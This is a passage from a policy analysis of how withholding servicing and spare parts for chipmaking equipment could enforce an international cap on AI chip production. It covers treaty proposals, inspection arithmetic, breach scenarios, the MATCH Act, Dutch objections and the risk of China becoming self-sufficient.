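- components and consumables, such as EUV masks and pellicles, process gases, photoresist and quartz parts for process chambers
- machines for advanced packaging

Suppliers would label parts with barcodes or radio tags and record each transfer, and inspectors would visit both suppliers and fabs. A company that hid a transfer, or whose stocks didn't match its records, could lose access to the goods on the register. Since fabs use up or wear out many of these goods, losing access would amount to a partial service cutoff.

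However, Al Ramiah and colleagues don't discuss calibration, repairs or fault diagnosis. They come closest in a passage about tracking finished chips, where they remark that governments could press violators by "denying upstream support from vendors". Their examples include EUV scanners but not the immersion scanners that Chinese fabs use to make AI chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures: controls on equipment and materials, inspections to check compliance with production caps, and fab shutdowns that governments could confirm with satellite images and electricity data.

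*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds export controls on chipmaking equipment in two and fab inspections in three. Both counts look slightly low, since Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose fab inspections, and Scher and Thiergart also recommend shared export controls on equipment. The comparison has no entry for servicing or spare parts. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, because secret fabs will become more practical if dangerous AI needs less computing power in the future. They leave open what should happen after a breach.

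People who focus on servicing usually want to withhold it outside of any agreement. CNAS (2025), for example, urged the United States to get allied companies to stop maintaining immersion scanners in China. Under such a cutoff, Chinese fabs could not regain servicing by accepting limits.

### A possible servicing scheme

The following scheme combines elements of these proposals, but nobody has put it forward as a whole. It assumes that the United States, China and the main supplier countries have agreed to limit AI chip production.

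Governments first declare every fab that can make chips at 28 nanometres or below, the draft treaty's threshold for advanced chips, and every lithography scanner in these fabs or in storage. Toolmakers give inspectors their sales records for comparison. The draft treaty allows 120 days for a similar register of AI chips and requires an update every 90 days. It also counts a broken AI chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. Scanners need the same rule, because a fab could otherwise report one as scrapped and move it to a secret site.

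Inspectors would track a short list of parts that wear out and that few companies make, such as laser chambers for DUV scanners and collector mirrors for EUV scanners. Each part would have a serial number, and the fab would have to hand in the old part to get a new one. It could keep a few spares so that a late delivery wouldn't stop production.

The number of spare parts a fab has in stock largely determines how soon a cutoff would affect it. Take a fab with ten immersion scanners that wears out one laser chamber a month. If it has three spares when deliveries stop, it can replace the next three chambers that wear out. The first scanner stops after four months and another stops each month, so half of them are out of use after eight months. With 12 spares, half would be out of use after 17 months.

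Every 90 days, the fab applies for permission to keep receiving parts and repairs. It submits its wafer totals and a count of its spare parts, and lets inspectors check a random sample of its machine logs. If the evidence is in order, the technical body must renew the permission, and supplier countries may not refuse over an unrelated dispute. The Korean-owned fabs in China have no such guarantee under their annual US licences. For Chinese-owned fabs, which could lose much of their servicing under the MATCH Act, the guarantee might be the scheme's main attraction.

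Negotiators would have to choose the voting rules carefully. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council makes decisions by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own fabs. The accused country could also block a cutoff if the council had to approve each one, but if the council instead had to approve each renewal, either country could cut off the other's fabs by withholding its approval.

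The technical body could avoid both problems by applying published criteria and letting a panel of supplier and customer countries hear appeals. The draft treaty also lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, and the scheme would have to drop that rule for servicing. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, presumably including the Netherlands and Japan.

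If the evidence is inconsistent, the technical body asks the fab's government to explain. The draft treaty requires the government to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the technical body can order an inspection, and the government must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A fab would struggle to hide much in a day, because a wafer can take months to finish and a large fab has tens of thousands in production at once.

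If the doubts remain, suppliers withhold more at each step:

| What has happened | What suppliers withhold |
|---|---|
| The fab can't explain a discrepancy | Upgrades and new machines |
| Inspectors confirm a breach, or the fab refuses to admit them | Also any listed parts beyond what the permitted output needs |
| The breach continues for another 30 days | All listed parts for that fab |
| The owner or government protects or hides the breach | All listed parts for the owner's other advanced fabs |

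Remote monitoring and inspections continue at every step, because stopping them would deprive inspectors of information when they need it most. Engineers also keep repairing faults that could injure people, such as gas leaks.

To get its servicing back, the fab has to stop the breach, admit inspectors and surrender the extra chips. If it has already sold them, it can accept a lower cap the next year instead. Inspectors then have 30 days to check compliance, after which deliveries resume automatically unless they find that the fab has not complied. The deadline protects the fab from a supplier country that wants to keep the cutoff in place.

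### A declared fab that exceeds its cap

Suppose the fab with ten scanners is allowed to make 280,000 wafers a year but is making 350,000. By the earlier estimate of about 29,000 wafers per laser chamber, it uses about 12 chambers a year, when it would need fewer than ten if it kept to the limit. Over 90 days, the difference is only about 0.6 of a chamber, too small to notice. Inspectors with only the parts orders might need a year to detect the breach.

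Inspectors could detect the excess production sooner from the lasers' pulse counts. Over 90 days, the counts would imply about 87,000 wafers, while the cap allows 70,000. If inspectors have calibrated both the pulses per pass and the passes per wafer to within 10%, the combined error is about 14%, so the fab has probably made at least 75,000 wafers. That is enough to justify asking the fab about it.

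The fab might reply that it had to print many wafers twice. Inspectors could test this by counting the wafers in production. In a fab running at a steady rate,

wafers in production = wafers started per month × months to finish each wafer.

By Little's law, the average number of wafers in a fab equals the rate at which it starts them multiplied by the average time each one takes. If each wafer takes four months, a fab that keeps to its cap should contain about 93,000 wafers, but this one contains about 117,000. Reprinting slows production, which could explain part of the difference, so inspectors would also check when the fab started each batch. They could seal the extra wafers before anyone turned them into finished chips.

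If the government refuses to admit inspectors, the technical body can only withhold parts. Rationing them would be slow, because if suppliers delivered only the 9.6 chambers a year that the permitted output requires, the fab could use its three spares to continue the breach for 15 months. If suppliers withheld all chambers, two scanners would stop within five months, and the remaining eight could make only 280,000 wafers a year.

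By then, the fab could have finished about 50,000 wafers above its cap, assuming it exceeded the cap for four months before the cutoff (90 days of data, then a month of questions). If all the extra wafers were for AI chips and each yielded 20 good dies, as in the earlier SMIC example, the fab would have made a million extra dies, more than 60% of Huawei's target for 2026. Withholding parts could end a persistent breach, but inspectors would have to track the extra chips to limit the damage.

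Servicing records would not reveal a breach in which the fab kept its total output at 280,000 wafers but switched from phone chips to AI processors. To detect that, inspectors would need mask records or samples from the production line.

### An undeclared fab with diverted machines

Suppose a government secretly equips a fab with seven immersion scanners, about as many as we estimated earlier that Huawei would need to meet its 2026 target. Some come from a declared fab that reported them as scrapped, and others from second-hand dealers abroad.

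ChinaTalk's *Lithography* argues that no Chinese company can run ASML's scanners in secret, because ASML keeps track of every one. That may be true of scanners that ASML still services, but its records of resold machines are probably less complete. The rule about scrapped machines would help, since inspectors would ask to see the remains. Inspectors would have more trouble with scanners that had dropped out of ASML's records before the agreement began.

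The secret fab would also need parts. Seven busy scanners wear out about eight laser chambers a year, and the secret fab couldn't order replacements itself. A declared fab could order them for it and hand in the secret fab's worn chambers in exchange, so the numbers of old and new chambers would match. Eight extra chambers would be too few to stand out among the roughly 410 that China's immersion scanners use each year.

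Comparing pulse counts could be far more precise than estimating output, because inspectors would not have to guess how many pulses went into each wafer. If the returned chambers had fired 320 billion more pulses than the declared scanners' logs recorded, someone must have used the chambers in other machines. This check depends on the toolmaker keeping a pulse count for each chamber and the fab being unable to alter it.

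ChinaTalk argues that export control officials need to know where spare parts go, because restricted and unrestricted scanners share most of them.

The evidence might still come too late. According to ChinaTalk, immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. New laser chambers fitted just before the government hid the machines would last about ten months. In that time, seven scanners could process about 200,000 wafers, enough for 4 million dies, if each wafer needs 35 immersion passes. If immersion scanners do all of the roughly 100 exposures each wafer needs, the seven could still process about 70,000 wafers, enough for 1.4 million dies.

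A secret fab with EUV scanners would be much harder to run because its engineers would lack the supplier relationships and maintenance skills that, according to War on the Rocks, are necessary to operate the scanners at a competitive scale.

Suppliers can't punish the secret fab directly, because it never received official servicing. They could withhold parts from the declared fab that passed on the chambers, and then from the owner's other fabs. This would pressure the owner, but it would also harm fabs that had followed the rules.

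Inspectors would still have to find the fab, and they could not search every industrial site because the draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. A fab's size and heavy electricity use would help them narrow the search. The government could then end the cutoff by declaring the fab and accepting monitoring. Under the draft treaty, the fab could resume making AI chips once the technical body was satisfied with the arrangements.

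### How the scheme compares with tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Chip tracking checks a declared fab more directly than servicing does, because inspectors count the product that the agreement limits. It would not reveal a secret fab, whose chips would never enter the tracking system. Inspectors at data centres can also check what the chips are doing, but only in the data centres they know about.

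| Method | What inspectors learn | What they could miss | How they or governments could stop a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the fab | How many new AI chips exist and where they go | Older chips, chips from secret fabs | Seize the chips or block their delivery |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips are there and how their owners use them | Hidden data centres | Switch off the power |
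| Servicing scheme | How heavily fabs use foreign machines | Existing chips, types of chip, fabs with domestic machines | Withhold parts, over several months or more |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that governments could find most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, unless the owners deliberately hid them. A data centre of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, whereas one with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container.

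Many chips would be hard to locate from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total, and servicing records can't help find the rest.

Servicing and spare parts could help stop new chips from adding to the number of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went into a monitored data centre, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. A secret fab would break that assumption. Comparing the pulse counts of returned laser chambers might expose a fab that chip tracking would miss, as long as the fab used foreign parts.

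In declared fabs, servicing would mainly give inspectors a second set of records. Wasil and colleagues warn that a fab could conceal some of its manufacturing capacity during an inspection. That would be harder if inspectors arrived with the toolmaker's list of machines and parts deliveries. A fab that falsified its wafer totals would also have to make them match records held by companies in other countries. Fab inspections need less preparation than a parts register, so an agreement could begin with inspections and add the register later.

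The scheme would add the most if a country expelled inspectors or left the agreement. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the country must give up its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

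One proposal is for members of an agreement to also build locks into AI chips that would stop the chips from working unless several countries renewed their permission. Such locks could disable existing chips, which a service cutoff can't do. But Scher and Thiergart expect such secure hardware to need two to five years of development, while fabs already depend on foreign parts. If a country left the agreement and kept its scanners, suppliers could stop delivering those parts without entering its territory.

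## Would the threat to withhold servicing be credible and quick enough?

A threat to stop deliveries can work before anyone carries it out, as long as a government tempted to break the agreement takes it seriously. Suppose the government would gain B from a breach and lose C if suppliers cut off its fabs, and it puts the chance of a cutoff at p. The threat outweighs the temptation only if

p × C > B.

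If the cutoff works slowly, C is smaller, because the government gets much of what it wanted before its losses begin. If the suppliers seem reluctant, p is smaller.

The need for several suppliers to act together also lowers p. If C is three times B, p has to be above one in three to deter a breach. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all have to take part, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. The chance that all three take part is 34%, which is barely enough. If Germany also had to take part, with the same 70% chance, p would fall to 24%, which is too low to deter a breach. Governments would probably be more likely to take part if they had bound themselves in advance.

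### The effect on a country's stock of chips

Suppose a country has 4 million AI chips and its fabs add 2 million a year. It breaks the agreement, and suppliers stop providing servicing and spare parts. The fabs keep producing at the same rate for a year, using up their spare parts, and then stop. Two years after the cutoff began, the country has 6 million chips, which is 25% fewer than the 8 million it would otherwise have had but 50% more than it started with.

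More generally, if S₀ is the original stock, r is yearly production and D is the number of years before production stops, the stock after T years is

S = S₀ + r × (T or D, whichever is smaller).

| When production stops | Chips after 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 million | 10 million | 14 million |
| After two years | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| After one year | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
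| At once | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |

Production would more likely decline gradually than stop on a particular day. If it fell steadily to zero over two years, the fabs would still make 2 million chips in that time, so the country would again end up with 6 million. If the government reserved its best scanners for AI chips and production only halved after the first year, the country would have 7 million.

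A one-year delay may be optimistic. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12–18 months of losing ASML's maintenance, but doesn't explain where the estimate comes from. Even if the estimate is right, fabs with lower yields would still be producing chips.

Chips already in data centres would keep working after a servicing cutoff. If 10% of them failed or were retired each year, their number would take more than six years to halve. A cutoff is therefore a reasonable response to a fab that exceeds its production cap year after year, but a poor response to a developer that starts a forbidden training run on chips it already has. The run could finish before the first scanner stopped.

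### China's imported and domestic chips

China's real numbers are smaller than those in the example, and much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. The figure doesn't separate imported chips from Chinese ones.

Estimates of Chinese production conflict. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, enough for 800,000 chips if each uses two, as its Ascend 910C does. IAPS expected China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies. Even if US companies made 20 million that year, about as many as Epoch AI counted worldwide, China would make only 200,000–400,000. Either Huawei's target is far above what IAPS thinks China can make, or IAPS was comparing processing power rather than numbers of chips.

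If China started with 1.1 million chips and added 800,000 domestic ones a year, it would have 2.7 million after two years. A cutoff that ended production after one year would reduce this by 30%, to 1.9 million. If China added 300,000 a year instead, the same cutoff would reduce its total by only 18%.

Imports would weaken the effect further. If China also bought 500,000 foreign chips a year, the cutoff would reduce its stock by 22% instead of 30% in the higher-production case. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, as Chow notes, although bills before Congress could restrict such sales.

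Foreign chips also tend to be more powerful. McGuire testified in November 2025 that the best Chinese AI chips had 20% of the processing power of the best American ones, and that Huawei's would have 4% of the power of Nvidia's by the end of 2027. At the 2025 ratio, 160,000 of the best American chips would provide as much processing power as Huawei's target for a year. It would take more H200s, since that is an older chip. Still, a government that allowed large chip sales would undo much of the effect of cutting off servicing.

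### What suppliers would lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In 2025 the share was 33%.

Servicing accounts for only a small part of the sales ASML could lose in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue there, $1–1.5 billion a year, but warns that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. IO+ also reported in November that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected a full servicing ban to cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. That would have been nearly €5 billion in 2025, several times the Chinese service revenue, so his figure presumably includes lost machine sales, as Bank of America's estimate of the same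 size does.

ASML could probably sell many of those machines elsewhere. It said in October that demand would exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). This is despite plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Dassen told analysts in 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on how many wafers the world needs, regardless of which country makes them (quoted by CSIS). However, the shortage may be mainly of EUV machines, which China can't buy anyway. ASML also couldn't replace the lost servicing income, because the scanners would still be in China.

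Other toolmakers would lose money too. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue. But some of them acknowledged that they didn't need the Chinese market for long-term growth.

These losses would be easier to accept in a boom than a slump, but suppliers can't choose when another country breaks an agreement. Members could reduce the problem by promising to compensate toolmakers. Replacing ASML's service revenue in China would cost a group of rich countries very little.

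### The Dutch government's objections

The Netherlands is the most important supplier country, and in November 2026 it firmly rejected an American attempt to decide for it. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, 2026). A week later, on a visit to Beijing, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said the Netherlands was focused on making sure the bill did not pass (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026).

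Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, went further, telling parliament on 26 November that if Congress adopted the bill, the Netherlands would try to stop it from taking effect, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise and unnecessary" and said the government would write to Congress, according to Xinhua's *Dutch trade minister plans U.S. visit to oppose MATCH Act* (2026).

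These statements don't rule out Dutch support for an AI agreement. Sjoerdsma objected partly because the bill covers technology that can't be used to make AI chips, and the government says it prefers voluntary cooperation and case-by-case licences. An agreement that the Netherlands helped write and that covered only fabs making AI chips would meet both concerns.

But the Dutch government also wants to protect its industry and its economic ties with China, and it would still want to after signing an agreement. It already backed away from an informal promise to restrict servicing in 2024. A Dutch commitment would be more believable if parliament wrote it into law before any breach, with licences that expired automatically.

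### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

The United States has tried and failed before to stop European companies from supplying a rival. In 1982, after martial law was imposed in Poland, the Reagan administration wanted to delay a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. ChinaTalk recounts that the administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the pipeline, with little consultation. European governments were also angry about Poland, but they told their companies to keep working. The administration lifted the sanctions a few months later.

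In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union despite the US embargo.

ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act would go better. American officials have spent years negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan, so the bill would not surprise either country. Both have also implicitly accepted some American jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment, by letting the United States act against smuggling through third countries. And European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as important to their security because it would reduce their dependence on OPEC oil, whereas today the main threat is to the profits of a few companies.

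The United States also has more leverage than it had then. McGuire points out that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's most advanced machines rely on components that only American companies make. Washington could therefore probably force some compliance. But an ally acting under pressure has little reason to do more than the minimum, and a service cutoff depends on its officials checking thousands of small shipments and visits.

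### How China could retaliate

China could hurt suppliers while its own fabs were still running on stockpiled parts. According to the October IO+ article, critics of the MATCH Act expect China to respond by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. China briefly limited rare earth exports in 2025. ASML was well prepared that time, but many other European manufacturers also need rare earths, and the Dutch government would have to weigh their losses as well as ASML's.

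In 2026 China also adopted decrees that set heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the Netherlands ordered ASML to stop servicing a Chinese fab, the company might have to break either Dutch or Chinese law. ASML has staff, stocks of parts and a repair centre in China, so the Chinese authorities could fine it or seize its property there.

An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring service contracts to allow a cutoff after a confirmed breach. A supplier that withdrew service would then be following terms China had accepted when it joined. But a Chinese government that had decided to abandon the agreement might punish the supplier anyway.

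ChinaTalk suggests that retaliation is milder when a president can say that the decision was out of his hands. Its example is the 1974 Jackson–Vanik amendment, in which Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union and other non-market economies even though the administration was trying to improve relations with Moscow. ChinaTalk says there was little backlash because the amendment came from Congress. But it admits that China may not care whether Congress or the president was responsible for the MATCH Act.

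The same reasoning favours automatic rules in an AI agreement. If a technical body used criteria that China had accepted to decide whether to renew a fab's servicing, China would gain less by pressuring the Dutch government, which could reasonably reply that it had no discretion.

### Who would act against an ally?

China would also ask what happens if the United States breaks the agreement. American AI companies depend on foreign servicing even more than Chinese ones do, because their chips come from fabs with EUV scanners. TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. The Netherlands or Japan could cut off servicing to TSMC's fabs.

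It is hard to imagine either government doing so. Both rely on the United States for their defence, and their toolmakers rely on American components. A cutoff would also mainly punish Taiwan for something Washington had done. ChinaTalk notes that allies did not break with the United States over threats to annex Greenland or withdraw from NATO, and offers this as reassurance that they would accept the MATCH Act. But it also suggests that they would not cut off TSMC or Intel to uphold an agreement with China.

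The lever is therefore technically strongest against the fabs that suppliers are least likely to cut off. In the formula at the start of this section, C would be very large for the United States, but p might be close to zero.

Even an impartial cutoff would affect the two countries differently. Epoch AI's figures imply about 17 advanced AI chips elsewhere for each one attributed to China. If every fab stopped at the same time, China would be stuck with that disadvantage. It might accept this in return for other limits on American AI, but it would have little reason to see the halt as neutral.

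Licences that expired automatically in every country would help a little. If the technical body refused to renew TSMC's licence, supplies would stop without the Dutch government having to act. To keep the fab supplied, the government would have to break the agreement openly. American pressure might well persuade it to do so, but other members would at least know.

China's nearest equivalent to the servicing lever is its control of rare earths, which it could threaten to withhold if the United States broke the agreement. But rare earths go into cars, wind turbines and many other products, so it would be hard to limit the threat to AI. China could instead rely more on inspections of American fabs and data centres, which would reveal a breach early, even if nobody was willing to punish it.

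### Do threats make China self-sufficient sooner?

A threat to withhold servicing becomes less effective if the other side learns to do without the supplier. Dassen said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Japan's 2019 export controls on hydrogen fluoride sped up South Korea's development of its own supply.

The same month, however, ASML's chief executive said that Chinese competitors had not made significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Chinese companies would try harder once they could no longer buy from ASML. Both statements also suit a company that wants to keep its Chinese customers.

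CSIS argues that China is already trying about as hard as it can. An official Chinese roadmap from 2015, three years before the current era of American chip controls, set targets for replacing foreign equipment:

| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers provide half of equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips | 2020 |
| Chinese suppliers provide half of 90-nanometre lithography machines | 2020 |
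| Chinese suppliers provide 30% of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips | 2025 |
| China makes DUV immersion scanners | 2025 |
| China makes EUV scanners | 2030 |

The House Select Committee estimates that China's main state chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. Yet in 2023 Chinese companies had only 3.2% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and, depending on the estimate, about 10–15% of the Chinese market.

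CSIS concludes from research by the investment firm Bernstein that a product's complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do. China came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them, even though the United States never restricted those machines. Naura, which makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, has found chips much harder.

Spending on research supports the same conclusion. The eight largest listed Chinese equipment companies increased it very quickly before the strict controls of 2022 and somewhat more slowly afterwards. CSIS suggests that growth slowed because these companies could not usefully spend much more and because the controls deprived them of foreign parts and advice. But it also offers another explanation, which is that Chinese fabs were rushing to buy foreign machines, leaving less demand for domestic ones.

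The evidence is fairly persuasive about the Chinese government, which has wanted its own scanners for more than a decade and is unlikely to stop because of a promise from the Dutch government. It is less persuasive about individual fabs. A fab that can get reliable ASML machines has little reason to struggle with an immature Chinese one, and toolmakers improve their machines by learning from the fabs that use them. YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019 simply because it feared future controls.

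CSIS's data also end before Aishengna began making immersion scanners in 2026. If those machines count, China has met the target it set in 2015, only about a year late.

Guaranteeing servicing for fabs that keep an agreement might therefore slow substitution somewhat without stopping it. The threat to withhold parts would weaken first for etching and deposition machines, because Chinese companies already make competitive ones. It would work for longer with immersion scanners, but negotiators would have to plan for it to stop working there too.

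### Denial and conditional supply

Denying servicing to China now, as the lever's main supporters want, conflicts with using the threat of withdrawal to enforce an agreement later. Suppose a fab can make 100,000 wafers a year with foreign servicing and 40,000 without it. If the suppliers are still there, a fab that breaks the agreement would lose servicing and make 60,000 fewer wafers a year. If the suppliers have already left for good, the fab makes 40,000 wafers a year whether or not it complies.

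Suppliers could still offer to return. At first, their return would add 60,000 wafers a year to the fab's output, but the fab would be training its own engineers and finding substitute parts. Once it could make 70,000 wafers a year alone, their return would add only 30,000. Returning would also get harder, since other people would have stripped or modified ASML's scanners and many of its former engineers would be working elsewhere.

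A threat deters only while there is something left to withhold. The House Select Committee comes close to recognising this when it describes the ability to cut China off from chipmaking equipment as a "tool of deterrence" that the United States would lose if China became self-sufficient. But it also recommends refusing almost all sales to restricted Chinese companies at once.

Supporters of strict controls can fairly reply that no agreement exists and there may never be one. Meanwhile, conditional supply would help China keep making chips. McGuire expects that China could keep making 7-nanometre chips "for the foreseeable future" if allied companies continue to service its machines, and that its production would probably degrade if they stopped. He credits existing controls with widening the best foreign chipmakers' lead over China from two generations in 2019 to three.

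Delay also makes a cutoff less effective. China bought 15–20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. IO+ reports that YMTC and CXMT have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. CSIS adds that because China will try to replace its suppliers anyway, half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls but few of the benefits.

A cutoff might even make an agreement more likely, because China would have something to gain from negotiating and would know that the suppliers were prepared to act. Inspectors would also have fewer AI chips to find if China's fabs made fewer in the meantime.

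This argument is much stronger for new machines than for servicing. ASML can't take back a scanner after delivering it, and the machine may work for 20 years. Suppliers provide servicing one visit or part at a time, so a government loses relatively little by waiting to withdraw it, as long as the fab can't stockpile many spares. Supplier countries could therefore stop selling immersion scanners to China now and keep servicing the existing ones under short licences, with limits on spare parts.

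Continued servicing would let those scanners keep making AI chips until an agreement was reached, perhaps several hundred thousand a year. Accepting this to keep the threat available might be worthwhile if serious negotiations were likely within two or three years. Otherwise, McGuire's case for stopping servicing now would be hard to rebut.

The wording of the law also affects how easily a president could restore servicing as part of a deal. ChinaTalk says that the MATCH Act would put chipmaking tools "off the table" in future negotiations, because no president could lift the controls alone. Under the April version's policy of denial, a president who had reached an agreement with China would probably need Congress to change the law before ASML's engineers could return to an advanced Chinese-owned fab. The licence system in the reported December compromise would let officials approve the visits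 without a change in the law.
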